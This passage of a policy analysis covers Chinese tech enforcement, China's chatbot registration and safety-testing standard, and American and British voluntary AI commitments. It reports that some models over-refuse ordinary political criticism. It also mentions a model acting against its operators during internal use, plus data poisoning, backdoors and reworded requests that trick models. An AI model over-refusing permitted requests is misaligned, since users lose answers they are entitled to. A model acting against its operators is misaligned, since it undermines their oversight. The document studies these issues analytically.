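The earliest figure, from DW, averages about 750 summonses a year, roughly one-fifteenth of the 2024 total. The full-year figure for 2022 is less certain, because Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023) describes the 8,608 platforms as "investigated". That figure is broadly in line with the half-year count of summonses in South China Morning Post's *China’s cyberspace watchdog reports ‘significant results’ in online platform regulation* (2022), and the newspaper reported a similar pace for early 2023. The last two rows come from China Daily's *China intensifies law enforcement in cyberspace* (2025) and MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026).

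Regulators issued about 8 fines for every 100 summonses in the first half of 2022 and 9 in 2025. In the city of Changsha, the regulator issued 259 summonses in 2025 but penalized only 15 companies, according to MLex's *China's Changsha cyberspace regulator details 2025 enforcement, flags seven cases*. Perhaps most companies corrected the problem, or officials didn't check. Most of the companies must have been small, since China doesn't have 11,000 large platforms. The totals therefore reflect routine policing of websites and are little evidence of how a company like Alibaba responds.

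### Ant's listing

Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, runs the payment app Alipay and had become a major lender to consumers and small businesses. Banks put up about 98% of the money for its loans, so Ant lost little when borrowers defaulted. It called itself a technology company, although nearly 90% of its revenue came from financial services. The central bank had been drafting stricter rules for such companies since 2018, but the securities regulator had fast-tracked Ant's listing to promote Shanghai's new technology market. Selling shares there and in Hong Kong would have raised about $34 billion.

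On 24 October 2020, Ant's founder Jack Ma told a financial conference in Shanghai that China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality. He also dismissed the Basel Accords, the international agreements on bank regulation, as a club for the elderly. Zhang reconstructs what followed:

- **31 October:** A committee under Vice-Premier Liu He decided that the same rules should apply to all financial business. A newspaper affiliated with the central bank began three days of commentaries rebutting Ma.
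- **2 November:** Four financial regulators summoned Ma and other Ant executives. On the same day they published a draft rule that would make online lenders supply at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank.
- **3 November:** The Shanghai Stock Exchange halted the listing, two days before trading was due to begin.
- **26 December:** The regulators summoned Ant again. They told it to separate payments from lending, hold more capital and reorganise as a financial holding company.
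- **April 2021:** Ant seemed slow to comply, so regulators summoned it with twelve other financial technology firms and made stricter, more specific demands.

The cancelled listing is weak evidence of Ant's obedience, because the exchange could stop the sale whatever Ant wanted. The order to reorganise is a better test, because only Ant could carry it out and doing so would hurt its most profitable business. Even after losing its listing, Ant moved so slowly that the regulators summoned it again. They fined it 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, more than two and a half years after the first meeting.

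### Alibaba's fine and the 34 companies

On 24 December 2020 the SAMR announced an investigation into Alibaba for making merchants "choose one from two", meaning they could sell on its platform or a rival's but not both. Its competitor JD.com had complained about the practice in 2015. Large cases of this kind could take years, but the SAMR finished this one in under four months. In April 2021 it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, 4% of its domestic sales in 2019. Alibaba thanked the regulator and promised to spend billions on lowering merchants' costs.

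The SAMR also gave Alibaba "administrative guidance", a list of sixteen requests that would run for three years. The requests were not legally binding and went well beyond the offence, covering data protection, consumer disputes and the fees that Alibaba charged merchants. Zhang sees no clear basis in competition law for such demands. Alibaba could have appealed the fine, which was a formal penalty, but the fine also gave it a reason to comply with requests that the SAMR probably could not have enforced on their own.

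Days later, four central bodies summoned 34 technology firms and gave them a month to end similar practices. All 34 published promises to comply. JD.com, which had made the original complaint about exclusive dealing, also promised to follow the laws on advertising, pricing and consumer protection. Later that month, the SAMR began investigating the food-delivery company Meituan for exclusive dealing. In May, eight ministries summoned ten delivery and ride-hailing firms about fees and the treatment of drivers, and all ten promised to review their operations. In October, the SAMR announced Meituan's fine, which brought the total for Meituan and Alibaba to about $3.3 billion.

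Alibaba's pledge to lower merchants' costs was more expensive than these promises, but Zhang doubts that such commitments would outlast the campaign. The guidance was vague, and there was no public procedure for deciding whether Alibaba had done enough.

Regulators also used summonses to address AI that spring. In March 2021 the CAC and the public security ministry called in eleven companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Xiaomi. They discussed "security assessments" and possible problems with voice-based social apps and deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, according to The Star's *China regulators held talks with Alibaba, Tencent, nine others on ‘deepfake’ tech*. The officials raised these risks before announcing any violation. A summons is well suited to this because, unlike a fine, it doesn't require an offence. Regulators later summoned AI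 developers in 2025 and 2026.

### Didi ignores advice

The CAC reportedly informally urged Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, to examine its data security before listing in America. Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021 anyway. Two days later the CAC announced a cybersecurity review of the company, the first major one of a Chinese technology firm. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app, so new users could not download it, though existing users could continue using it.

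Zhang thinks the CAC timed the announcement to damage Didi's reputation in retaliation. The timing also hurt investors who had bought the shares only days before. In December 2021 Didi said it would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Its shareholders approved the plan in May 2022, and trading there ended in June. In July the CAC fined the company 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and also fined its two top executives. The app returned to Chinese app stores in January 2023, about eighteen months after its removal.

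Didi did not follow the CAC's advice, but the harsher measures led it to give up the listing it had just obtained. The CAC also turned its advice into a rule for later companies. Within days of opening the review, it published draft measures requiring companies with large amounts of user data to pass a cybersecurity review before listing abroad.

Removal from app stores works against a business that constantly needs new users. It would put less pressure on an AI laboratory that publishes its model weights and has few consumer users, but a chatbot with a large Chinese audience would be vulnerable in much the same way as Didi.

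### Why regulation swings

In May 2020, the central government's annual work report still called for a "cautious and tolerant" approach to platforms. Many observers explained the later reversal as revenge for Ma's speech, a factional struggle or a drive for Party control over private business. Zhang instead argues that officials at each level of a strict hierarchy first had reasons to regulate too little, and then had reasons to regulate too much.

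In the quiet phase, the leaders want growth but have neither the time nor the expertise to follow each industry. Regulators know more, but they risk their careers if they obstruct something the leaders favour. Companies lobby the leaders and look for gaps between agencies, as Ant did by calling itself a technology firm. Censorship muffles complaints from drivers, merchants and customers. The leaders therefore step in only after problems have grown enough to threaten the financial system or public order.

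Once they do, every agency has a reason to show loyalty and to enlarge its powers. The central bank proposed breaking up payment companies that abused their position, a remedy that competition law did not provide. The SAMR's antitrust bureau rose in rank and planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150. In the United States, courts can slow such a swing, as when a federal judge threw out government antitrust cases against Facebook in June 2021. Chinese agencies face little such resistance, so they tend to go too far.

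The theory explains why so many agencies moved at once, which personal revenge against Ma would not. It is less convincing about what the leaders knew. The central bank was publishing rules on digital finance in the summer of 2020, and the committee under Liu He had existed since 2017 to coordinate financial regulators, so at least some senior officials probably understood Ant's business before Ma's speech. The leaders may have known about the risks and tolerated them while growth mattered more, which would produce the same swing without any lack of information.

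Under a rival interpretation, Beijing's wish for control stayed constant and only its methods changed. In early 2023, as the campaign wound down, the investment manager Brock Silvers told CNN that Beijing had made "a concession to economic reality" and had not changed its mind. In *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings*, he points to the golden shares the state was then acquiring as a quieter way to keep control. If Zhang is right, AI developers should expect long periods of leniency that end suddenly after a scandal or accident. Silvers's account implies that pressure should continue in less visible forms even when official policy is friendly.

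### What the campaign cost

The fines were probably the smallest part of the companies' losses. Alibaba, Meituan and Didi together paid about $4.5 billion, less than the roughly $7.7 billion that Tencent alone pledged to social and environmental projects in 2021. The founders of Tencent and Meituan each pledged roughly another $2 billion in shares. No regulator had formally ordered these pledges. Zhang describes the campaign as moving income from shareholders to users, workers and the public, so some of the companies' losses were gains for other people. But pledged money may not have been spent yet, and charities chosen to please officials may not be the best use of it.

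The platforms lost far more in market value than in fines. A commonly quoted figure is more than $1 trillion, but it includes losses caused by pandemic lockdowns, the property slump that began in 2021 and the threat that American exchanges would expel Chinese companies. Share movements around a surprise announcement better separate the campaign's effect from these other causes, because the pandemic affected many companies over a long period. Didi's shares fell by about a fifth on the first trading day after its app was removed from app stores. This method still measures only investors' expectations, and only for listed companies.

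Lost start-ups and inventions are harder to estimate. One approach is to compare investment in consumer platforms with investment in industries that the campaign left alone, since both faced the same lockdowns. But the government was also encouraging chips and other advanced technology. If money moved from delivery apps to chipmakers, the comparison would exaggerate the damage, because part of the gap would be extra investment in chipmakers. Zhang counts this shift as a benefit to the state, as the campaign gave officials more leverage to steer companies towards cutting-edge technology and away from foreign stock markets.

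The leaders' behaviour suggests that they thought the cost was substantial. By January 2023 Beijing was signalling an end to the campaign, while the economy faltered and the Party needed private firms to provide jobs. Liu He, whose committee had cleared the way for action against Ant, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that China would support the private sector.

### When regulators have to ask again

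Online retailers and delivery companies later fought a price war that repeated summonses failed to end. On 13 May 2025 the SAMR and four other bodies summoned JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba's delivery service Ele.me, Digital Policy Alert reported. The regulators told the companies to obey a list of existing laws and compete according to the rules. In July the SAMR met the same three again and asked them to compete rationally. On 13 February 2026 it summoned seven platforms, including JD.com, Meituan and Alibaba. *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (Bao, 2026) describes this as the third intervention in a year and the broadest.

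Four months later, Beijing's city regulator summoned five shopping platforms and listed their faults in more detail. Alibaba's Taobao had advertised a subsidy of 10 billion yuan without confirming that it had put up the money, and Pinduoduo could not produce documents for a similar offer, according to Global Times' *Major e-commerce platforms in China summoned by market regulator* (2026). On 17 June the SAMR published draft rules on food-delivery subsidies, again citing price wars and "irrational competition" (AsiaOne, *China issues draft rules on food delivery subsidy*, 2026). Yin's *New rules worked out to tighten scrutiny of food delivery platforms* (2026) describes a ban on selling below cost and on forcing merchants to join subsidy schemes.

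The meetings may have made the price war milder, but the SAMR would have had less reason to write new rules if the meetings had worked. Part of the difficulty is that a platform that stops offering discounts loses customers to any rival that continues, even if all of them would prefer to stop. A request for "rational competition" is also so vague that a company can claim to have complied while changing very little.

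Officials objected to the travel platform Ctrip's own terms for hotels and homestays. Regulators in Guizhou province summoned it with four other platforms in August 2025, and the city of Zhengzhou summoned it separately and issued a formal correction order in September. Ng found that Ctrip made no real progress in response to either authority. A homestay owners' association said the company denied any monopolistic conduct and blamed "cognitive discrepancies". The SAMR opened its own investigation in January 2026 and in July imposed a penalty of 5.18 billion yuan, including 1.66 billion in confiscated illegal gains.

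Ng concludes that local authorities lack the power to compel a national platform, and that companies use a summons to delay when they expect no penalty for ignoring it. In April 2021 the 34 companies had just seen what happened to Ant and Alibaba, and they all promised to comply within days. The campaign was long over by 2025, when provincial officials summoned Ctrip. The difference in response fits the idea that the effect of a summons depends on the threat behind it, although Ctrip had to change how it made money, while the companies in 2021 were only making promises.

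Even the threat of a very large fine seems to have had a limited effect over time. In December 2021 China's antitrust chief declared an early victory over "choose one from two". Less than four years later, Guizhou's officials identified the practice again at their meeting with Ctrip, Meituan and the other travel platforms.

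## China's approval of chatbots before release, 2023 to 2026

From 2020 to 2022, China mostly summoned and fined companies after they had done something officials disliked. Since 15 August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect, companies have also had to register a chatbot with the authorities before opening it to the Chinese public. This requirement affects far more AI companies than golden shares do, because it applies to any developer that wants ordinary Chinese users.

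### Who has to register

The 2023 measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to serve the public in mainland China. They expressly include foreign providers, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins. OpenAI would be subject to them if it offered ChatGPT there. Providers must register services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots.

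Companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. A laboratory can train a model, test it, let its own engineers use it and sell access to customers abroad without registering anything.

A company that offers its own model applies for approval through its local internet office, and the CAC completes the national filing. If an app only calls a model that is already on the national list, the local office can register it without the CAC. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps had completed the local registration, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services (September to October 2026)*. Every app must show users the name and number of the registered model it runs on.

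Some services also need an older kind of filing, the algorithm filing. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require it for recommendation systems and for synthetic text, voices and images, if the service can influence public opinion (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *A Panorama of China's AI Regulations*). A chatbot maker may therefore have to describe its algorithm in one filing and pass a safety assessment for another.

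Registration works much like a licence, because a company has to pass an assessment and wait for its number before it can launch. The Chinese name for the procedure, *beian*, means putting something on file, which sounds more like a notification.

### Questions, keywords and pass marks

A national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 sets out what the assessment should contain. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, pornography and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and twelve concern business conduct or other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

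The table gives the main thresholds. The samples of 300 and the refusal rates come from Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance vendor, and the rest come from the translated standard.

| What assessors check | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Each source of training data | No more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Training data after filtering | 96% acceptable in a manual check of at least 4,000 items; 98% in an automated check of at least 10% of the data |
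| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated weekly |
| Questions that test for all 31 risks | At least 2,000, updated monthly; 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500; in a sample of 300, it must refuse at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500; in a sample of 300, it may refuse no more than 5% |

The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything about China. The state wants chatbots to discuss these subjects, but within official limits.

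The overall pass marks are fairly loose. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 50 (2.5%) about inciting subversion, so a model could in principle fail all of them and still score 90%. It could also fail every such question in the refusal test, where the minimum is 20 out of 500, and still pass. A regulator would be unlikely to approve that model, which suggests that officials' judgement matters at least as much as the published pass marks.

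The 90% requirement applies to "model-generated content", which the standard defines as the model's direct output before any other processing. A developer therefore can't meet it by filtering out forbidden answers. It has to train the restrictions into the model's weights, so people who download the model get the restrictions too.

This is formally a recommended standard, as the letters GB/T in its number indicate, but according to its introduction it supports filing and registration. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it. Companies are unlikely to have proposed thresholds they could not meet, so a pass is weaker evidence of obedience than it would be if officials had written the test alone. CSET doubts that the state can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese developers compete so hard and update their models so quickly.

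### Months of waiting and staff to employ

In February 2026, Beijing officials said that the average filing time in the city had fallen from four months to two after they began guiding companies individually (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Beijing is the best place to measure the delay because it has more filed services than any other part of the country. It had 325 by 28 October, about a quarter of the national total (Qianlong, *Beijing Adds Six Registered Generative AI Services*, 2026). But the officials were advertising their own efficiency, and services that worry them may wait much longer than the average.

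A two-month wait is long in an industry where a leading model can be overtaken within a few months, but developers probably don't wait that long for every new version. The standard calls for another in-house assessment after an important update, and the CAC's latest notice lists only one change to an existing filing in two months. The delay therefore mainly affects new services and new companies.

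The number of filings has kept rising. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 446 national filings in 2025, bringing the total to 748. The CAC's later total implies 497 more in the first ten months of 2026. Registration has evidently not stopped companies from launching chatbots, though the lists leave out companies that gave up or never applied.

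Compliance also takes staff. Companies must employ enough people to monitor a service of its size. Those who label training data can't also review the labels for the same task, and someone has to keep the keywords and test questions up to date. No public source gives the total cost of compliance. The Star reported that Zhipu, in its listing documents, told investors that complying with half a dozen or more AI regulations was a substantial burden. A platform like Alibaba can use censors and software it already has, so the same rules are probably a greater burden for a start-up.

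Large companies can also try to make a rule less burdensome before it becomes final. Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told the New York Times that some influential technology companies had successfully lobbied for changes to draft policies.

### What Chinese models refuse to discuss

If the tests influence developers, the effect should show in what their models refuse, but simple refusal rates are a poor measure of it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked how several models handled material from Wikipedia between July and September 2025. DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, which falls between the rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%).

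DeepSeek refused to discuss topics including freedom of speech in China, liberalism in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's refusals concerned political issues and animosity in general. An emulated version of ChatGPT in the same study also refused some Chinese topics, including the one-child policy, so a refusal to discuss China is not enough to show that Chinese regulation caused it.

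*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with influence campaigns, gave 19 models 50 well-founded claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. It compared each model's compliance rate on these claims with its rate on other, harmless political claims. For ten of the models, compliance fell by less than 10 percentage points on the claims about China. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often with those claims (83%) than with the harmless ones (70%). However, the study attributes part of two Chinese laboratories' low scores to political censorship, which a reader might have mistaken for caution about propaganda without this comparison.

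The most informative experiments change one detail of a request and keep the rest the same. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten American, Chinese and community-built models this way. One experiment set the same political activity in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China, which general caution about politics would not explain.

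In another experiment, the Chinese models refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity was peaceful and supported the government. Studies of Chinese social media had found a similar pattern, in which censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

The models were also less precise than the human censors. They refused some criticism that had little to do with organising people, although they could tell criticism from organising when asked. Liu and colleagues had predicted this because a company risks punishment for a forbidden answer but little for an unnecessary refusal. The standard's limit on refusals should discourage such refusals, but its list of subjects that a model should answer doesn't specifically include criticism of the government, so a model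 can pass while refusing much of it.

The models were more likely in Chinese than in English to steer away from a question instead of openly refusing, so a study that counts only explicit refusals in English will miss some of the censorship. The strictest models were not the hardest to trick with a reworded request.

### Filters, weights and training data

A company's app may not answer a sensitive question for several reasons. A filter may block the question before it reaches the model, the model may refuse because of its training, or another filter may replace the model's answer. Someone who downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer avoids the company's filters, but the model keeps whatever it learned in training. They can undo some of that by training it further.

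*InfoOps Bench* found signs of blocking by the provider, separate from refusal by the model. Liu and colleagues could not separate the two, but the gap between requests about China and requests about other places also appeared in open-weight models. This would be expected if companies train models to pass a test of their direct output and then publish similar weights abroad. In this way, a rule meant for the Chinese public can affect users outside China's jurisdiction.

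It is harder to say how much of this comes from developers obeying the state. A model may avoid a topic because its developer trained it to, or because it learned from a Chinese internet that was already censored and filled with state media. In the second case, the state has influenced the model without the developer having to obey anyone. The two cases overlap, because the standard also tells developers to filter their training data. Liu and colleagues say that comparing Chinese and American models can't show the causal effect of regulation, since the models also differ in data, design and training.

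A better comparison would put the same questions to a company's app and to its downloaded weights, which would show what the filters add. Another would compare versions from before and after a change in the official rules. This would help to isolate the effect of regulation, particularly if models that the company sells only abroad did not change.

Chinese developers seem to follow political instructions quite reliably, but this puts them at little disadvantage in the home market, where every competitor faces the same rules. The experiments don't show whether censorship makes a model worse at mathematics or programming. The measured damage is to answers about politics, and it mostly affects users. China had 602 million users of generative AI by the spring of 2026.

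### Enforcement in 2026

On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced penalties for three ByteDance services that had broken the rules on labelling AI-generated content: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. Since 2025, such content has had to carry a visible label and hidden data that helps to trace its origin. Regulators summoned the services, warned them and ordered corrections, according to *Jimeng AI*, DoNews' page of news about the product. China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), which does not name the companies, reports that regulators also penalised the individuals responsible.

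Neither report mentions a fine. ByteDance released its next video model, Seedance 2.5, three months later, so the case doesn't seem to have held back its development. The case does show that registration and a state director on the board had not ensured that the company followed a fairly simple technical rule.

Two days after the labelling case, the CAC announced a wider campaign against disorder in AI applications. The targets included unregistered models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", which means planting material that corrupts what a model learns. The CAC published its first results on 6 July. Digital Policy Alert lists them as the outcome of an investigation "involving" Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, the Chinese name of MiniMax. This makes the five companies look like suspects. But the CAC's statement, in Xinhua's *First Phase of the Campaign against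 Disorder in AI Applications* (2026), holds them up as examples of good practice:

- Huawei had added checks on registration and labelling to its app store.
- Alibaba had improved its keyword blocking and its matching of known illegal content.
- Zhipu had built a model to review text and images, with extra checks for users who change their purpose partway through a conversation.
- MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
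- DeepSeek was screening its training data for samples that someone might have planted to manipulate the model.

The statement is publicity. It gives no test results for these measures and doesn't say whether the companies introduced them because of the campaign.

Officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products in the campaign's first phase, several times the number of services and apps that had registered, though the figures aren't directly comparable. The 14,000 include websites and individual chatbot characters, and many had presumably broken rules other than the duty to register. But the campaign did target unregistered models, which suggests that small operators didn't reliably register. Officials also took down nine open-source datasets, a sign that enforcement can reach training data as well as finished services.

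The second phase dealt with what people made with AI. By 2 September, platforms had removed another 5.61 million items, and regulators had acted against about 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *Second Phase of the Campaign against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026). Examples included fake disaster scenes, imitations of public figures and lurid new versions of *Journey to the West*, a classic Chinese novel. The statement praised Doubao, Alibaba's Qianwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Wenxin for checking their training material strictly and limiting forbidden output. The published cases concerned users and minor apps, so they are little evidence of how a frontier developer responds to a serious penalty.

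### Separate rules for companion chatbots

In April 2026 the CAC and four other bodies also issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on 15 July. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, so they cover a company's companion app but not its coding tool.

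A provider must assess the service before launch and send a report to the provincial internet office. It must do so again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. If a user threatens suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to a machine.

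Latham & Watkins report that training data for companion services must comply with socialist core values. Officials had dropped a similar requirement from the general measures in 2023. They may have found it easier to insist on the requirement for companion apps, which are a small part of the industry. A developer that uses one general model for both its companion app and its work assistant may have trouble applying the requirement to only one of them.

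Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a problem faces a small fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health is harmed. But regulators can also stop new users from signing up or order the service to close, and app stores must check a companion app's paperwork before listing it. A company like MiniMax, which runs the popular companion app Xingye, would worry much more about these measures than about the fine. The CAC's list for September and October included one human-like service among its 133 new filings.

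### Dangers outside the tests

The standard's 31 risks do not include a model helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, or a model escaping human control. Some dangerous answers might fall under the headings for terrorism or national security, so a developer could include a few questions about explosives or poisons among those its model should refuse. That would show whether the model refused those questions, but not how much it could help a skilled person who got past its refusals.

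The standard requires developers to check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and to watch for attempts to manipulate the model or steal data. These checks protect the service from attackers, but they don't measure how good the model itself is at attacking other people's computers.

Other rules address some AI risks, but none appears to require a test for these dangers before release. Ethics-review measures from March 2026 require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up committees and carry out reviews. Certain projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need review by outside experts. A committee could examine biological or cyber risks, but Latham & Watkins' summary of the measures mentions no required test of a model's dangerous abilities. The amended Cybersecurity Law calls for risk monitoring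 and safety assessments in general terms. China still had no general AI law in July 2026, when the NDRC said it would speed up work on one, according to *AI Monthly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree.

The approval rules exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory's most capable model while it is used only internally. That period may last months, and the model could cause serious harm during it if it helped a member of staff steal secrets or acted against its operators' wishes. Chinese regulators can delay a public launch, and they have made developers test for forbidden speech in great detail. They could fairly easily add questions about weapons or hacking to the same procedure, but they would need a different rule to require testing before a developer starts using a model internally.

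## Voluntary promises and government testing in the United States and Britain, 2023 to 2026

A main concern of American and British AI policy since 2023 has been dangers that China's chatbot tests don't cover, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. For most of that time, neither government made developers pass a test before releasing a model. Both governments instead collected public promises from companies and set up institutes to test the models that companies agreed to share.

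### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to have staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased model weights against theft. They also promised to reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated images and audio, and publish what their models could and could not do. The last two commitments, on research into social risks and on using AI for problems such as climate change, were much vaguer.

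The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market. A company could have released a model as capable as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best at the time, without the commitments applying to it. The September text covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. There was also no penalty for breaking them. The Federal Trade Commission could in principle treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "advance privacy".

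At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Britain and South Korea obtained more specific promises from AI companies. *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the British government's announcement, lists 16 signatories, including Zhipu. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its own threshold. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

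The companies could choose their own thresholds. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also lets their approaches "evolve in the future" if they explain the changes publicly. It sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

Most of the 16 companies did not keep every part of the promise, according to a February 2025 report by The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies. The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft earlier that month. By November 2025 there were 20 signatories, and eight of them (40%) had still published nothing, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This part of the promise required only a document. By comparison, about 10% of China's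 listed state-owned firms had failed to write the Party into their charters, although a safety framework takes more work than a charter clause.

### Two attempts to score the companies

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments on what they had published by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 and Apple met four.

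These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose it gets no credit, though only one of the eight commitments required publication. Other scores are too generous. The average for marking AI-generated pictures and sound was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but would probably have done so anyway to attract customers.

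The companies' average score was lowest for security of model weights. The study gives this average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but 22.9% can't be right if, as the study also reports, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with it.

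The second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the 12 published Seoul frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

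The table shows six large developers' White House scores alongside their scores for risk governance, the part of the second study that covers who makes safety decisions and who checks them.

| Company | White House commitments kept, on public evidence | Risk governance in its safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 49% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 77% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 25% |
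| Amazon | 67% | 21% |
| Meta | 67% | 15% |

The two columns use different scales, so the drop from left to right means little. Google's change in rank is more interesting. It was third for keeping its promises to the White House, but last of the six for saying who could stop a risky release.

Most frameworks left that decision open with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". All 12 scored below 25% for defining an acceptable level of risk in terms that an outsider could check, and seven of them scored zero for internal audits. Such loose wording makes it hard to show that a company has broken a promise, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) finds that it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. Anthropic had agreed to an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether it followed its procedures.

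### Rewriting a promise

xAI's framework of February 2025 committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The August version dropped this. It also replaced "would" with "may" in several places, so that a promise to notify the police immediately became a statement that xAI might notify them. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had weakened some of its wording as well. Neither company clearly justified the changes, and their internal practice may have stayed the same.

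Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which since 2023 had committed it to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outran its safety measures. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version on 24 February, without that commitment. The company gave "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as its reasons, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The new version did add regular risk reports and reviews by outsiders. By July the policy had reached version 3.4.

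The pause was probably the hardest promise in the policy to keep, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition made it harder. The withdrawal may not have broken the Seoul commitments, which let companies change their approach if they explain why. A government that relies on such promises can learn what a company currently intends, but the promises give it no power to stop the company from changing its plans.

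### The reporting duty that lasted fifteen months

The United States also briefly had a compulsory rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so the order targeted the next generation of models. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

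Companies had to report what models they were training or planned to train, who owned the model weights, how they protected those weights, and how their models had performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release models.

The order could compel reports because it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents direct industry towards military needs. One section lets the government demand information from companies about the country's industrial capacity, and wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics thought it a stretch to apply a law about war production to commercial chatbots. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

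President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. He didn't need a vote in Congress because Biden had issued the order without one. The reports were confidential, so there is little evidence of whether they affected any developer's plans. The White House commitments had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal, and they remained in place.

### What a government tester receives

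The American testing body began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name, CAISI, in 2025. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, which it later renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The three companies in that title signed in May 2026. The parent agency's announcement, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the arrangement in outline:

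- CAISI can test models before the public gets them, and again afterwards.
- Companies often supply a version with some or all safeguards removed, so that testers can measure what the model is able to do even if the public version would refuse.
- Specialists from other parts of government can take part, and some tests can happen in classified facilities.
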